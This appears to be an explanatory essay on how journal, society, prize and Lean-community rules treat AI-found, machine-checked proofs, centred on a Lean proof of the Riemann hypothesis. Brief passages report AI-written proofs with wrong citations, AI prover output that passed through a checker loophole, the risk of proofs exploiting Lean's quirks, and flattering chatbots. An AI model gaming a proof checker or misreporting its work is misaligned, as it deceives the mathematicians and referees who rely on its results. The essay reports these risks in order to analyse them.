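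Not every reader is as persistent as Tao. Thurston's papers on foliations were also hard to read, and he thought they had driven students away. The better lesson from Tao's experience is that anyone explaining a proof should be honest about which steps are difficult. A human author can also describe the false starts that led to the final idea. Tao notes that users can learn little about how AI tools, especially companies' private models, found a proof. If companies also published the failed attempts, a person or another AI system would have much better material for a motivated explanation.

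Cohn argues that nobody can absorb a deep idea passively from a book, a video or even a personal tutor; people have to question it and reconstruct it for themselves. An AI system that answers questions at any hour might make this much easier. It could also leave readers feeling that they understand an argument they couldn't reproduce, so the questions about missing assumptions are useful for readers as well as speakers.

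An AI-written explanation may also misdescribe the proof. A kernel checks the code but not the commentary, so a fluent explanation could describe an argument with a gap even though the formal proof has none. Readers would then understand an argument that doesn't prove the theorem. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by having the explanation's main steps formalised separately. They would still have to compare the formal steps with the prose, but those steps would be much shorter than the original code.

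## The rules of journals, prize bodies and mathematical societies

When a proof assistant's kernel has accepted a proof that nobody can explain, a journal editor still has to decide whether to publish it, and a prize committee whether to award the prize. Both follow rules, most of which were written when every proof had a human author who could answer questions about it.

### What journals and societies ask of authors

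The Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page gives the policy on computer-assisted proofs that the journal adopted after its trouble with the Kepler conjecture. The editors will consider such proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems and divide each proof into two parts. The human part reduces the original problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check it "in the traditional manner". For the computer part, they examine how the authors guarded against errors.

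One danger is round-off error, which occurs because a computer stores a limited number of digits. Authors can rule it out with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. For example, 1/3 becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334. Tripling that range gives 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the right answer, 1. The editors want code that an interested person can readily check, to limit programming mistakes, and repeated calculations, to limit machine faults. The journal prints the human part of the proof and keeps the code and output on its website.

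This division suits Hales's proof, which had a long written argument as well as calculations. Alpöge released no such argument. The formal statement would not qualify as the human part, even if anyone can check the rest of the code with a kernel, because the editors describe the human part as a reduction of the problem, and restating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean does not reduce it. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* also require a PDF written in English, French or German, so 17 million lines of Lean would not qualify as a submission.

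The guidelines also require every manuscript to include a declaration of AI use. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors must describe the contribution and specify where it appears in the paper. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for the submission, including its correctness and the accuracy of its citations. Many of the AI solutions at First Proof would have broken the rule on citations. The requirement that authors be human excludes the bylines that AI companies prefer. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

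The guidelines don't specify what authors must do before they can take responsibility for an AI's proof. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five new results about Banach spaces, which are vector spaces, often infinite-dimensional, that analysts study. OpenAI's models produced the key ideas and proofs. Acuaviva and Acuaviva read the proofs, checked the arguments and references, corrected minor mistakes, and accepted responsibility for the mathematics, although nobody had formally verified it. They kept to one field because whoever checks a proof needs to know its definitions and literature. Authors who work this way can't publish AI proofs faster than they can read them.

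*Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) describes a more awkward case. Prompted by Ioannis Tsiokos, an OpenAI model found a three-dimensional shape whose copies fill space, but never in a repeating pattern. Tsiokos shared a 61-page paper but said he understood only the intuitive geometric argument, not the mathematics. Chaim Goodman-Strauss then distilled the proof into eight pages built around a diagram of matching arrows. Someone in Tsiokos's position could sign the declaration that the *Annals* requires, but Goodman-Strauss would be better able to answer readers' questions about the proof.

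Mathematical societies mainly ask for openness. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) ask authors to give enough detail for experts to validate a proof, and to let independent researchers examine all the relevant calculations. Each research community decides the rest. Alpöge's release let outsiders examine every calculation. Whether it gave enough detail depends on whether validating a proof means replaying it on a computer or following its argument, a distinction that hardly mattered in 2017.

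The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) policy requires authors to say in the paper where and how they used a computer, make the code available, and comment it properly. The volunteers who unpacked Alpöge's archive found no comments, so the archive as released would fail the commenting requirement, even though comments don't affect a kernel's check.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which has thousands of signatories according to Quanta, states that mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI in their research but are responsible for the continued flourishing of their discipline. It also calls for reserving credit for humans. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formal proofs, called it "a well-thought-through response", according to The Next Web, so support for the declaration doesn't imply distrust of proof assistants.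 The declaration's recommendations bind an author only if a journal or an employer adopts them.

### The Clay Institute's conditions

The Clay Mathematics Institute has the most elaborate rules, as one might expect with a million dollars at stake for each problem. Its board approved the current version in September 2018. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), it can award a prize only if:

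- a "qualifying outlet" has published the solution;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- the global mathematics community has generally accepted the solution; and
- the solution satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed publication with a worldwide reputation, named editors and a process for having suitable experts verify each paper. The institute can relax these requirements if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. This exception allows for a proof that, like Perelman's, was never submitted to a journal. It might also cover Lean code, since acceptance by several kernels is an excellent reason to consider a proof likely to be correct.

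The institute doesn't take submissions because it considers a plausible solution "effectively unmissable". To judge whether mathematicians accept a solution, it may consider articles and books by independent researchers, conferences, awards, and any other sign of consensus. If it then decides to examine the solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.

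The committee only advises. The institute decides whether each condition is met and whether to pay, gives the solver no explanation, and normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years. The final arbiter for the prize is therefore the institute, acting on its own judgment of what the mathematical community thinks, rather than the referees or the community itself. The institute can reconsider a refusal if new information comes to light, but only after another two years.

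A two-year wait would have been more than enough to expose the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which people did within three days, but too short for Voevodsky's paper, which several groups studied for about six years before he found the false lemma. The wait also starts only at publication. If the Kepler conjecture had been a prize problem under these rules, the institute could not have considered Hales's proof until 2007, two years after the main paper appeared and nine years after he announced the result.

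### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute has been careful not to rule on either proof. In September, it wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". Gamburd describes the institute as contemplating the announcement. The institute later wrote that it had recognised the excitement surrounding "claims". The European Mathematical Society was similarly guarded in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), calling the result a milestone but writing only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved".

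Scientific American warned that some mathematicians might call OpenAI's use of an outside force a loophole. The rules favour OpenAI here, because they tie the prize to the official description of the problem, which allows such a force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the description, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The institute could still decide that the answer is unsatisfactory, since that judgement is also at its discretion.

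It would be harder to decide whom to pay. The rules provide for one person, several solvers or their heirs, but don't mention companies or AI models. The institute also gives special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and can include their authors in the award. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa would be obvious candidates, since Quanta reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. This provision would not help Tristan Buckmaster, who complains that OpenAI used his unpublished work with Alpöge. The pair's November proof needs no outside force, so the institute has a second solution to consider.

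On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Riemann proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and acknowledged that the proof had been formally verified, but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It conceded that its rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, but upheld their principles, which it said concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

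However, the 2018 rules require acceptance and do not mention understanding. The institute assumes that mathematicians accept a proof because they understand it, but in November many accepted that the Riemann hypothesis was true because kernels had checked the proof. If that counts as general acceptance, the proof could meet the condition before anyone can explain the theta lifts. The December statement suggests that the institute will not read the rules this way, and its reading will prevail because only the institute has the authority to interpret them.

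### Standards from the Lean community

In December 2025 the Lean community had neither an agreed standard for certifying a major theorem nor a well-tested tool for doing so. Rute opened the discussion on its forum by warning that there was no clear notion of correctness for proofs written by people or AI systems that might exploit Lean's quirks. He described one tool, Comparator, as "at best, in beta" and didn't know whether anyone used it. According to the Lean FRO's *About* page, Comparator launched in June 2026, two months after the Lean Kernel Arena. Five months later, volunteers used it to certify the statement of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

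Niels Voss recalled in the discussion that some proofs in a 2025 paper about the AI model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false. The researchers used an old version of Lean in which a failed search command could silently fill a gap with `sorry`. A list of the axioms used in each proof would have revealed this.

Referees also lacked guidance. Elliot Glazer imagined one who receives a prose paper with a technical lemma proved in Lean and doesn't know what to check. The best advice he could offer was to consult a Lean expert. For famous problems, he suggested a website where anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and receive congratulations or the first error. Buzzard doubted that better instructions would help with people who insist on a wrong proof, because they would believe a flattering chatbot instead of reading the instructions.

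Rute was more hopeful. He had twice seen complete outsiders prove theorems close to his own field, and although both proofs were unreadable, mathematicians refereed them anyway. The reviewer who rejected Fukui's magic-square paper suggested another route for outsiders, advising Fukui to formalise the argument and make the formal proof public before submitting it anywhere. Fukui had never written Lean before and needed months, with AI agents doing most of the typing. This was one reviewer's advice, but if a journal made it policy, it would shift much of the checking from referees to authors.

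Public registries can hold such proofs. In August 2026 Kim Morrison launched Palomar, which the Lean FRO describes as a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. Another project, Tau Ceti, began a month earlier to collect mathematics that AI writes in Lean on top of Mathlib. People decide what it should cover, and AI systems review the contributions against published criteria. Stange and Harriss, summarising De Toffoli and Duede, say that mathematics is knowledge a community has digested, "not a registry of results." Mathematicians can use a registry to find out which results they may rely on, but it can't supply that digested knowledge.

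### Checked theorems with practical consequences

Even when nobody doubts a theorem, people may need experts to tell them what to do about it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results and that Lean checked the proofs. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

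The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. That bound describes how the running time grows with the problem size n, but not how long an attack on a particular key would take. Both 2 to the power (log₂ n)² and 2 to the power (log₂ n)³ are quasi-polynomial, but at n = 1,024 the first is 2¹⁰⁰ and the second is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A kernel can confirm the theorem, but someone still has to work out whether it applies to the systems people use and how much computation an attack would take.

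The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it had made its own assessment and remained confident in its standards. Neither body needed to referee the proofs first. The panel's forecast about future attacks is an expert judgement that nobody could have stated as a theorem for Lean to check.

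### One proof under four sets of rules

The Riemann proof shows how differently these rules treat a proof that exists only as code.

| Rules | Who or what decides | The proof as released | What could reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Mathematics* | Editors, advised by referees | Not a submission until someone writes a paper | An error that leads to a correction or retraction |
| London Mathematical Society | Editors, advised by referees | Also needs a paper, and comments in the code | The same |
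| Clay Mathematics Institute | The institute, after two years and general acceptance | Needs a qualifying publication before the wait can start | After a refusal, new information and two more years |
| Lean community | Kernels, once people have vetted the statement | Certified on 21 November | A bug in the checkers or a mistake in the statement |

If the institute accepted the November release as a qualifying publication, it could consider a prize no earlier than 20 November 2028, whereas the Lean community took one day. Fukui argues that the institute's rules belong to a time when acceptance had to build slowly because nobody could check correctness directly. He thinks that time has passed for problems with an agreed formal statement. A prize committee would still have to choose the statement, but it could do so in advance.

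Paying as soon as a kernel accepts a proof would create a new risk, though. When someone proposed automatic rewards for Lean proofs in 2024, members of the forum immediately thought of ways to cheat. Mario Carneiro pointed out that money would encourage people to find and exploit faults in Lean. A million-dollar prize for the Hodge conjecture would also encourage them to keep any soundness bug they found secret. A delay gives others time to find the exploit, but it need not be two years. A few months of attempts to break the proof, with rewards for anyone who succeeds, might be enough to protect against a fault in the checker. The rest of the wait makes sense only if the institute is also waiting for people to understand the proof.

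The delay does little harm to mathematics itself, because anyone can already use the Riemann hypothesis in a proof, whether or not the institute has paid the prize for it. The delay does harm people who need recognition, especially those without a job in mathematics or a famous collaborator.

Any rule that starts with journal publication puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Fukui says that some journals rejected other papers of his in 2026 without sending them to referees, citing readability, scope or a suspicion that AI had written the text. He admits that some of the criticism was fair, but none of the editors had checked the mathematics. The Clay institute doesn't take submissions either. Its rules are based on the assumption that a proof will be impossible to miss, and an unknown author whom no journal will publish has to hope that this is true. The institute can relax its conditions, but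 that doesn't help until someone with a reputation has looked at the proof.

A kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but the Lean community's procedure has its own barriers. It favours problems that people can state with existing definitions, and large proofs need expensive computers. It also gives AI companies no reason to make their proofs readable. As Gamburd observes, companies can train a model on a proof checker's verdicts at no cost, and those verdicts are the same for a clear proof and an obscure one. Journals can give companies a reason by refusing to publish a proof until someone has written an account that people can follow.

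Fukui's history of refereeing suggests that such rules can change. Written referee reports began only in the 1830s, at the Royal Society, and *Nature* did not require them for every paper until 1973.

The Clay institute would have to change its rules, or interpret them generously, to pay for the understanding it now asks for. The rules allow it to reward people who solve a problem and people whose earlier ideas made the solution possible, but make no provision for someone who explains a proof afterwards. If a mathematician spends the next two years turning Alpöge's code into an argument that others can follow, the institute may decide that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets its conditions and award the million dollars to somebody else.
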